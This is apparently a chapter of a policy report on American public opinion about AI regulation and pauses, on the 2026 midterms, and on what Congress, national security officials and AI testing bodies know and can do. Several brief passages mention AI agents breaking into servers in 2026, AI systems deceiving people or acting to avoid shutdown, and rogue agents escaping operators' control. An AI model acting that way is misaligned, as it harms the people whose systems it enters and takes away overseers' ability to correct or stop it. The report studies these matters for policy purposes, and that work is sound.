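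Demand for regulation has grown slowly. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate the use of AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Navigator's figure rose six points from December 2025, to 66%. Annenberg's rose from 65% to 68% between spring and summer, but that could be chance. Over the same few months, opposition to a new data center in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, so opinion can move quickly when an issue affects people locally.

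These questions use "AI" broadly, so someone who wants more regulation may be thinking of scams, fake videos or a chatbot that talks to children. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. A large majority for "regulation" is therefore weak evidence of support for any particular rule on AGI-level systems. Questions about a pause are better evidence, because they often describe such systems.

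### The same ban at 63% and 21%

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a survey commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. The survey covered 1,007 likely voters, recruited from volunteer online panels, on June 10 and 11, 2026. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, but some of the wording probably helped the institute's side. The option for standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the option for no regulation placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users.

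The institute also asked people to agree or disagree with statements, and 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. But people in surveys tend to agree with the statements they are given, and ordinary voters have little obvious reason to oppose an off switch. To its credit, the institute published the full wording and tried eight versions of its questions about federal oversight. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, and the lower half of that range is in line with the independent polls.

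The survey's respondents compared three policies: no regulation, mandatory standards, and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

The difference between 63% and 21% means that at least 42% of voters would take the ban over doing nothing but wouldn't pick it over standards. For them, a ban is a second choice. This probably explains much of the apparent disagreement among polls about a halt:

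| Pollster | The halt | What else people could choose | Support for the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban | Mandatory standards | 21% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Temporary pause on AI that outperforms people at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | Opposing the pause | 67% |
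| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety | Slowing down, or either of two other options | 30% |

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) surveyed 1,509 adults and comes closest to asking about AGI-level systems. Only 16% opposed the pause. But the question opened by attributing the idea to "some experts" and didn't offer a milder policy. Many supporters might have chosen a slowdown instead.

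A halt can also sound quite different depending on how the pollster describes it. The AI Policy Institute found 82% agreement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. For a company close to building such a system, that would be a halt. Yet only 21% chose the institute's ban over mandatory standards. (The ban also had a lower threshold, since it covered anything more powerful than today's systems.)

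The Future of Life Institute (2025), which later organized the public appeal to prohibit superintelligence, polled 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. These shares add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of respondents must have supported both policies, although strictly speaking a country can't do both at once. These respondents probably want much more caution but have no firm view on what form it should take.

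The same is likely true of a survey by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, which Mousicos (2026) describes in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. In late September 2026, 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Opposing this work is easier than supporting a law with prison terms for doing it.

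Smaller changes in wording matter less. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about a proposed six-month pause and found 58% to 61% support, depending on the version. The research group Rethink Priorities repeated the question but said that "some" technology leaders, rather than more than 1,000, had signed the letter calling for the pause. It found 51% support, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* The difference is 7 to 10 points, part of which may come from the change of pollster, whereas changing the alternative moved the AI Policy Institute's result by 42 points.

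A ban would have to compete with the three bills before Congress that would regulate frontier AI without banning it, so for a member of Congress, 21% and 30% are better guides to a ban's popularity than 67%.

### Naming a cost, or China

People who oppose early rules often say that polls leave out the price. Several pollsters have tried to include it.

In a 2025 Gallup poll sponsored by the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of adults preferred that the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. Among Republicans, 79% preferred to keep the rules. The sponsor is a think tank concerned with American technological leadership and had no obvious reason to hope for this result.

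*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked a similar question but named China. About 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The majority for caution was about as large as in Gallup's poll, where the stated downside was slower development rather than falling behind other countries. Support for speed was higher in Fox's poll, perhaps because the question named China, but almost none of Fox's respondents were unsure, compared with 11% of Gallup's.

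In April, the polling firm Change Research put the trade-off more bluntly to 2,702 registered voters. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. More Republicans favored regulation than opposed it on those terms. Most voters in an earlier survey by the same firm also wanted to keep America's lead, so voters weren't indifferent to China, but they put stricter rules first when they had to choose.

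Support was lower still when the question was about strict regulation. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59% wanted AI "strictly regulated" because of its potential risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Supporters of strict regulation still outnumbered the other group by more than two to one, but their share was 21 points below Gallup's figure for merely maintaining rules.

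These questions are a weaker test than they look. 64% of adults already think AI is moving too fast, and for them "even if it slows down AI development" describes an added benefit of regulation rather than a drawback. The warning about China may also be less persuasive than it was. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36% of Americans think China is already ahead in developing AI and only 12% think the United States is. People who believe the United States has already lost its lead have less reason to worry that regulation would give it away.

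A question about delayed medicine would be a better test, because someone who accepts waiting longer for a better chatbot might answer differently about a cancer drug that arrives two years late. Annenberg found in the spring that 57% of Americans expected AI to help medical research, a much higher share than for any other area it asked about. Amodei's argument against a long halt rests on this benefit.

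Polls that ask people to rate goals one at a time give some idea of priorities, but they don't show which goal a person would sacrifice for another, because a person can rate both as very important. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC survey called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. When Pew asked about American leadership in AI, the figure was a similar 43%, with 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats.

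### An experiment with paired proposals

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people weigh several features of a policy together. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The method is called a conjoint experiment. Each respondent saw two invented proposals for regulating AI side by side and picked one. The proposals varied in three ways:

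- **Aim:** safety or innovation
- **Regulator:** the government or the technology companies themselves
- **Level:** national or international

Suppose people are choosing between two proposals. Proposal A puts safety first, lets companies regulate themselves and applies in one country. Proposal B puts innovation first and relies on governments working together internationally. Someone who picks A may care about safety, trust companies or dislike international bodies, and it's impossible to tell which from one choice. But the combinations vary across thousands of pairs, so a safety-first approach appears about equally often with every mix of the other features. If people pick safety-first proposals more often, safety must be the reason.

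People chose safety-first proposals about 56% of the time and innovation-first ones about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. Their preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large.

The 12-point gap somewhat understates the preference for safety because it includes pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. If pairing were purely random, half the pairs would be like this, and the safety-first proposal would have to win about 62% of the rest to produce the same gap. That is a clear majority but well below the 80% in Gallup's two-way question. Part of the difference comes from the other countries, and part probably comes from the other features people had to consider and from careless answers, which pull every result in such an experiment toward 50%.

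The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, somewhat weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but by too little to rule out chance. Yet China was among the countries where people agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation. Many Chinese respondents apparently want rules without wanting them to put safety ahead of innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in less developed countries with large AI industries may care more about growth.

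Left-right ideology made no difference to what people wanted from AI rules. People who saw AI as riskier, less predictable or more likely to affect them personally cared more about safety. If these perceptions cause the greater concern for safety, a serious accident could quickly raise support for strict rules, and several years without one could lower it. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less about safety, which may matter because lawmakers and their advisers mostly come from that group.

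The experiment covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The safety result was much the same in all three, so it might extend to AGI-level systems, but participants were not asked about them. The experiment also predates the break-ins of 2026. Like most of the polls, it used the words "safety" and "innovation" without quantifying either.

### Who should make the rules

Most Americans don't trust AI companies to regulate themselves. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 3% had a lot. On a broader question from Gallup (2026), 27% trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. The White House's current review is voluntary, but the AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

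But many people doubt the government too. In the January Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than those who trust either one.

Navigator asked people to choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33%. AI companies and an international organization each got 21%. The word "independent" may partly explain why 86% favored "independent safety standards" in Quinnipiac's poll. On this evidence, the public might accept the independent testers in the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts more readily than the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators.

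Opinion on state AI laws depends heavily on the question. When Annenberg asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% said the federal government, 15% said the states and 33% weren't sure. Wanting the federal government to lead doesn't necessarily mean wanting it to block state laws in the meantime. When the AI Policy Institute asked about federal preemption, only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI, while half would let them regulate until Congress acts and another 20% would let them continue indefinitely.

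Support for international rules is weaker. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May whether the United States should coordinate its AI rules with other countries or act independently, and they split 51% to 49%. About 6 in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate, and about 6 in 10 Republicans did not. Support was higher, 55% to 26%, when the AI Policy Institute asked about coordinating with allies. In the conjoint experiment, American respondents had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. A treaty to halt or slow AI would need both the United States and China, and it would start with much less public support in either country than a domestic safety standard has in the United States.

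## What the public knows and whether it votes on AI

Seven in ten Americans call themselves knowledgeable about AI, but when a polling firm tested 2,000 adults in late 2025, fewer than half knew that AI can deceive people. In the November 2026 midterms, the economy mattered much more to voters than AI did. Data centers were the AI issue they cared most about, but a vote against a local data center is weak evidence of how the voter views AGI.

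The large majorities for stricter rules therefore rest on modest knowledge and put only modest pressure on politicians. That doesn't necessarily make them unreliable.

### What people know

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% in 2024. But people's ratings of their own knowledge are a poor measure of what they know.

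A better measure of public knowledge comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published. The firm listed 16 abilities and asked when AI would have each one, with "already can" and "never" among the answers. About a quarter of adults got at least 12 right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15% got fewer than 8. Many knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and even fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down, which are the two abilities that matter most for rules on AGI-level systems.

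In this survey, people who understood AI better wanted more rules, which is evidence against the idea that support for rules comes from misunderstanding. These high scorers were also more impressed by AI's benefits, and 91% of them thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68% of low scorers. And 79% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. These differences may be partly because low scorers were less engaged, since they agreed less with arguments on both sides.

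Among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, however, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who work in AI and 39% of low scorers. So polls that test knowledge and polls that ask people to rate their own could lead to opposite conclusions about whether knowledge makes people want rules. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the research group GovAI, found a similarly mixed pattern, in which people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it but can also worry more about particular risks.

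Few people have a settled idea of AGI or superintelligence, so Bryson Gillette had to describe "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI to respondents before asking about them. Their answers are therefore partly reactions to a description they had just read. Although it said many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, few respondents expected such a fast transition. Fear of one therefore can't explain most of the public's caution.

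Three-quarters of respondents expected companies to develop expert-level AI, and two-thirds expected superhuman AI. Half thought developers would build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. Many people apparently want strict rules but don't expect them.

### What people expect by 2030

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared the American public with Anthropic's staff. They surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees in August 2026, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

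| Expectation or experience | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| With AI, a task it suits takes me a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

Part of the gap exists because people have different jobs. Many Anthropic employees write software, which AI does unusually well. A programmer who expects AI to take over most of their work and a nurse who expects it to take over very little could both be right.

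The Nobel question is a fairer comparison because it is the same for everyone. Anthropic's staff see new models first, but their money and careers also depend on those models. The public's 39% looks low given OpenAI's fluid-flow proof, which came a few weeks after the survey, although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

Still, the public's expectations are high by historical standards. Sacher's team put each person's answers into an economic model. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* reports that the median American's answers implied economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, about twice the usual American rate, while the median employee's implied 17.1%.

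In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. If the public came to share the staff's view of AI's abilities, it might become much more worried about jobs. But belief in powerful AI doesn't always make people pessimistic about jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that 73% of AI experts are positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the public.

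### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

On election day, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led Gallup's October list of voter issues (Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026)). Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) also put the economy first. An AP-NORC survey that did ask about AI found it well behind the economy and living costs (EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026)).

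These rankings probably understate concern about AI a little. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64% feared AI would cost people their jobs. A voter with that fear might well answer "the economy" when a pollster asks for the top issue.

Data centers are the exception to AI's low salience. They were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, though not the most important one (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). Opposition to having one nearby had already risen by 12 points between spring and summer. The share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment also rose, from 41% to 53% in a year (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, September 2026).

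A low ranking matters because politicians respond mainly to people who might change their vote. In a hypothetical district, 240,000 voters want stricter AI rules and 30,000 want lighter ones. Suppose the issue would lead 1% of the first group to switch candidates, or 2,400 voters, and 10% of the second, or 3,000, perhaps because they work in the industry. A candidate who only wanted to win would support lighter rules, even though polls showed voters favoring stricter ones eight to one.

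Data centers have more political force because people who live near one have something definite to lose. But an official can satisfy them by moving the building to another county or making its owner pay for the electricity, neither of which would change what a company trains inside it.

### The midterms

Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, took opposing sides on AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, as well as Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Anna Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South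 Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also supported AI rules and campaigned on AI safety. The race is poor evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act, partly because the campaign was often about other things. For example, one early advertisement from Leading the Future's side attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a software company that supplies the immigration authorities.

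In South Carolina's Senate race, Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The nickname may have helped, but no Democrat had won a Senate election in the state since 1998, so Andrews's win probably had a much larger cause than AI. Stan also reports that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. If voters had chosen mainly on AI policy, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future.

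*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. The exit polls partly support this, since most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area and still voted mostly for Republican candidates, so for them, at least, the issue didn't outweigh party.

Ballot measures show voters' opinion of data centers more clearly, because no candidate or party is attached to them. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41. (Places that hold such a vote usually have organized opponents already, so the national figure would be less lopsided.)

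It is harder to tell what the campaign money achieved. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how a super PAC can look powerful by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. The main cryptocurrency network backed the winner in about 92% of its races, but in only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side that crypto and AI groups supported lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by November 4. But crypto groups supplied more than two-thirds of the two industries' money, including $64 million in one Ohio race, so those defeats aren't mainly a verdict on AI.

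The industry seems to have noticed the public mood. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported in October that AI super PACs, facing a bipartisan backlash, were changing tactics. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Money may still influence lawmakers who fear becoming the next target, but for now members of Congress have less reason to think that voting for AI rules will end their careers.

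### Hearing both sides

Ordinary polls catch people before they have thought much about a subject. A few projects have given them information and arguments first.

In 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed 3,610 registered voters on several proposed AI rules and showed them arguments for and against each, which experts on both sides had checked. Afterwards, about 8 in 10 voters, including roughly three-quarters of Republicans, wanted AI programs to pass a test before companies could use them for decisions such as hiring and medical care. Voters gave their views only at the end, so the results don't show how many changed their minds. But support was as high as in ordinary polls, even after voters had seen the best counterarguments that opponents could fit into a short survey.

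People can also make finer distinctions when they have time. In 2019, British researchers assembled two citizens' juries of 18 people each, who spent several days hearing from experts. The researchers asked them to choose between an accurate AI system that can't explain its decisions and a less accurate one that can. For medical decisions, the jurors mostly chose accuracy. For hiring and criminal justice, they gave explanations at least as much weight. They didn't need to know how a neural network works to make this distinction.

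Neither project dealt with AGI or a halt. The closest parallel is a South Korean forum on nuclear power in 2017. President Moon Jae-in had promised to cancel two reactors that were nearly 30% built, but then let a panel of 471 citizens decide. At first, 37% wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to cancel them and the rest were undecided. After weeks of study and a three-day meeting, the panelists had to choose, and 60% voted to finish the reactors. However, 53% wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in the long run. The government completed the reactors.

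A similar forum on superintelligence could plausibly reject an immediate ban but still ask for strict control, which is roughly what Americans already choose when pollsters offer both options. The comparison is imperfect because the Korean panel was judging a familiar technology on which the country had already spent a lot of money.

### Can uninformed voters be right about rules?

Opponents of early rules can argue that support based on so little knowledge will collapse once people see the rules' drawbacks. Supporters can reply that voters don't have to understand a technology to decide who should be responsible for the damage it does, just as most airline passengers want planes inspected even though they know little about engines.

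The political scientist Arthur Lupia found good evidence for the second view in California's 1988 vote on five competing car insurance measures. Voters who knew almost nothing about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry wanted, voted much like voters who had studied them. This shortcut works less well for AI, because leading AI companies and their executives finance both sides through groups whose names don't indicate what the groups want.

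Nuclear power is a harder test. In a long-running series of American polls, 69% approved of building more reactors in 1977. Only 46% did in 1979, soon after the accident at Three Mile Island, although the accident released little radiation and killed nobody directly. After Chernobyl in 1986, the figure was 34%. Opinion was as changeable as the first view predicts, but it moved toward caution, and support took decades to recover. By 2025, about 6 in 10 Americans favored nuclear energy again.

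The break-ins of July 2026 had no effect on opinion comparable to that of Three Mile Island. More than 100,000 people left their homes after that accident, while most Americans never came into contact with the servers that AI agents entered. An AI accident would probably have to frighten people in their own lives before it shifted opinion as much.

After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany's parliament voted by a huge majority to close every reactor by the end of 2022. When the last three shut down in April 2023, after a winter of high energy prices, 59% of Germans in a television poll thought closing them was wrong. A ban on advanced AI passed in the weeks after a disaster could lose public support in the same way, especially if people came to believe it was delaying medical treatments.

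Opinion on gene editing was much steadier. In early 2018, Pew found that 72% of Americans approved of changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but only 19% approved of doing it to make the baby more intelligent. That November, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and scientists around the world condemned his experiment. A month later, AP-NORC found that about 7 in 10 Americans favored editing to prevent an incurable disease, while fewer than 1 in 5 favored it for intelligence. The two polls' questions differed somewhat, and the experiment had no visible victims. Still, people seem to have judged gene editing by its purpose, and the scandal gave them no reason to judge those purposes differently.

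People who want AI companies to pass safety tests or pay for the harm they cause are making similar judgments about responsibility. Anthropic found that 47% of Americans favored legal liability for harm, while only 15% trusted AI companies to make the decisions. These preferences will probably last, but support for a ban is more likely to change with events because it depends on guesses about how dangerous AI is and what people would lose without it.

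Because the public knows little about AI, few voters could distinguish a law that lets officials block a dangerous model from one that only requires its developer to publish a safety plan. A legislature could pass the weaker law, call it AI safety, and satisfy much of the public demand for rules without giving officials any power to stop an AGI-level system.

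## What lawmakers and officials know and what governments can do

By January 2026, few members of Congress had spoken publicly about AGI, though several have since written serious bills that would cover it. National security officials seem to have thought about it more. Most of those surveyed in 2026 expected AGI-like systems by 2032, and many doubted their institutions could respond in time. The federal body that tests frontier models has about $15 million this year, no permanent director and no legal power over companies.

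Some of this is easy to fix. Britain hired a strong team of testers within months by paying them properly. It is harder to give testers legal authority or to make sure anyone acts on their findings.

### What members of Congress have said

An experiment in January 2026, which cost about $300, gives a rough picture of how members of Congress view AI. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for every member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about AI endangering humanity, and how much they cared about competing with China.

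About 20 members of Congress, or roughly 4%, took AGI seriously. Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from another 151, more than a quarter. The list of members who took AGI seriously names ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, so party made little difference there, though it made more difference to what they feared. Most of the members who spoke of a threat to humanity were Democrats, while six of the ten Republicans worried mainly about losing a race to China, so taking AGI very seriously can also lead a member to oppose guardrails.

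The method has weaknesses. Members who say nothing in public may know a lot, and a staffer may have written a member's public statement. The bar for inclusion was also low. Representative Eric Burlison made the list for a statement that AI would probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, which someone who had never heard of AGI could have said. A language model's scores are noisy, though they looked reasonable in spot checks.

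The list also leaves out people it should probably include. Of the main sponsors of the three bills that would let the government block a model, only Don Beyer is on it. Lori Trahan, Adam Schiff, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy are missing, and so is Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI and led the House's AI task force in 2024. Some of them may have taken up the subject after January, but Obernolte clearly did so earlier. His absence suggests that the scan measures who talks about AGI better than it measures who understands AI.

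Three of the most worried members have technical training. Bill Foster used neural networks as a particle physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Beyer was studying for a master's in machine learning at 75. But Obernolte has similar training and has spent much of his effort on limiting state AI laws, so these three cases don't show that knowledge makes lawmakers cautious.

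Given the year's incidents and bills, a scan today would almost certainly find more than 20 members who take the issue seriously, but a majority would require many more. A bill needs 218 votes in a full House and usually 60 in the Senate, and most of those votes will come from people who have never worked on AI.

### What national security officials expect

The evidence about officials is better. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked 111 national security practitioners more than 70 questions between April 30 and July 15, 2026, for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). Of these practitioners, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Some were former under secretaries or retired generals.

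The survey defined AGI-like systems as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Most respondents (63%) expected such systems by 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035. Their median date for superintelligence was 2038, though 20 people said it would never come. They split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, with 39% confident and 39% skeptical.

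The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped with this survey, got a median year of 2050 from its own panel of AI experts. That panel used a much stricter test, which probably explains a good part of the 18-year gap. The security officials also aren't practiced forecasters. Nineteen of them contradicted themselves, for example by giving a 10% chance of AGI by 2035 but a 50% chance by 2032.

The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Opinions differed enormously, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. (The press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports that 33% of respondents "expected" this, which is a different claim and a mistake.)

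The 33% is hard to reconcile with the finding that only 26% of respondents saw a 10% or greater chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Respondents may think that an uncontrolled system would usually do limited harm, or many may have had something milder in mind, such as an agent that gets loose for a few days, while others imagined a permanent takeover. The very wide range of answers suggests that people read the question differently.

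The most quoted result is that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. This is based on the 56 security officials, about half the sample, who gave a definite answer to both questions. They chose from ranges, and 25 put the actual risk in a higher range than the acceptable risk, 9 put both in the same range, and 22 put the actual risk in a lower one. The 9 did not necessarily think the risk was too high, since someone who chose 1% to 5% for both might think the risk is 2% and be willing to accept 4%. The firm finding is therefore that 45% of those who answered both questions think the risk is too high, even as their government races to adopt the technology.

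Their answers about institutions deserve more trust than their forecasts, because they have worked in these institutions and nobody has experience with AGI. Asked for the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response, 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% chose coordination with companies. In written answers, many complained that the government lacks the staff to test AI and so depends on what vendors tell it. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," and several said there was no process for turning a warning sign into a decision.

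Only 10% of respondents wanted developers to prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading companies are trying to build. Of the 42 people who completed a section on cybersecurity, 85% wanted oversight in place before agents gained the hacking abilities the section described. A quarter of that group thought it would be difficult or impossible for operators to regain control of a rogue agent, and nearly half said it depended on how the developer had built the system.

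The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, supported the survey and took part in the project. The think tank invited 350 people through its own networks, asked some of them to suggest others, and paid $150 for each completed survey. People who worry about AI were probably more willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes on it, a kind of bias that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge. But respondents were divided when asked to weigh safety against speed, with 32% leaning toward safety, 29% leaning toward speed, and 38% wanting a balance. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the answers don't reflect that news.

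### Who explains AI to Congress

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technology, and the office produced some 750 reports for congressional committees. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* explains that a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, had to approve the reports. Republicans under Newt Gingrich closed the office in 1995 to save money. It then cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's dollars.

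The office was useful because it could contradict the people promoting a technology, including the government. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, on President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. Carter concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect defense was too remote to base policy on. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office refused. A similar paper could examine whether a company's safeguards for an AGI-level model would work.

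The office's weakness was speed, as its full reports often took more than a year. A report on frontier AI that took that long would describe models nobody used any more. Congress would need advice that is faster as well as independent.

A science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, now does part of the job. The team has grown from 49 people in 2019 to more than 100, but it covers all of science. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer it is "better than nothing". Outside groups also place technologists in congressional offices on fellowships. These fellows help the offices that get them, though critics say too many of the programs have ties to the tech industry.

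Companies fill much of the remaining gap. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million. The total is more than the old office's budget in today's money, although much of the spending was on subjects other than AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation says staffers come to him with instructions no more specific than that their boss "wants to do something on AI". Companies can afford to offer many briefings, and staffers in that position will take one from anyone who offers.

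Germany kept its equivalent office, which produced a parliamentary study of generative AI within about six months of ChatGPT's release. Zach Graves, Hammond's colleague, thinks a modern American version would cost close to $100 million a year. That is a tiny share of the federal budget, and Congress could approve it without any action by executive agencies. Kosar says Congress hasn't done so because voters think it already has too many staff.

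### The testing bodies

CAISI has very good people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI. Officials had CAISI test Anthropic's models days before the June export letter took them offline. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the tests seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. Neither the companies nor the rest of the government is legally required to listen to CAISI.

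CAISI is also small. Congress gave it $10 million, out of $1.85 billion for its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). A $10 million loan spread over two years brings this year's total to about $15 million. IFP, a think tank that favors faster technological progress, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year, about the price of one F-35A fighter jet, to carry out its tasks under the president's AI Action Plan.

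| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $15 million this year | Almost six times as much as CAISI | €46 million to start with |
| Can demand access to a model | No | No | Yes |
| Can take a model off the market | No | No | Yes |
| Works on national security | Yes | Yes | No |

The AI Office has the strongest powers of these bodies, but it started with less than half the money that Britain gave its testers, who have no powers. The budgets aren't strictly comparable, because the AI Office also does work other than testing.

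Britain's institute shows what a government can do with money and flexible hiring. The government founded it in 2023 with £100 million and exempted it from many civil service rules on pay and recruitment. Negele and colleagues report that it had a team of leading researchers within three months. It now has more than three times CAISI's staff. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, so its findings can quickly reach someone who can act on them.

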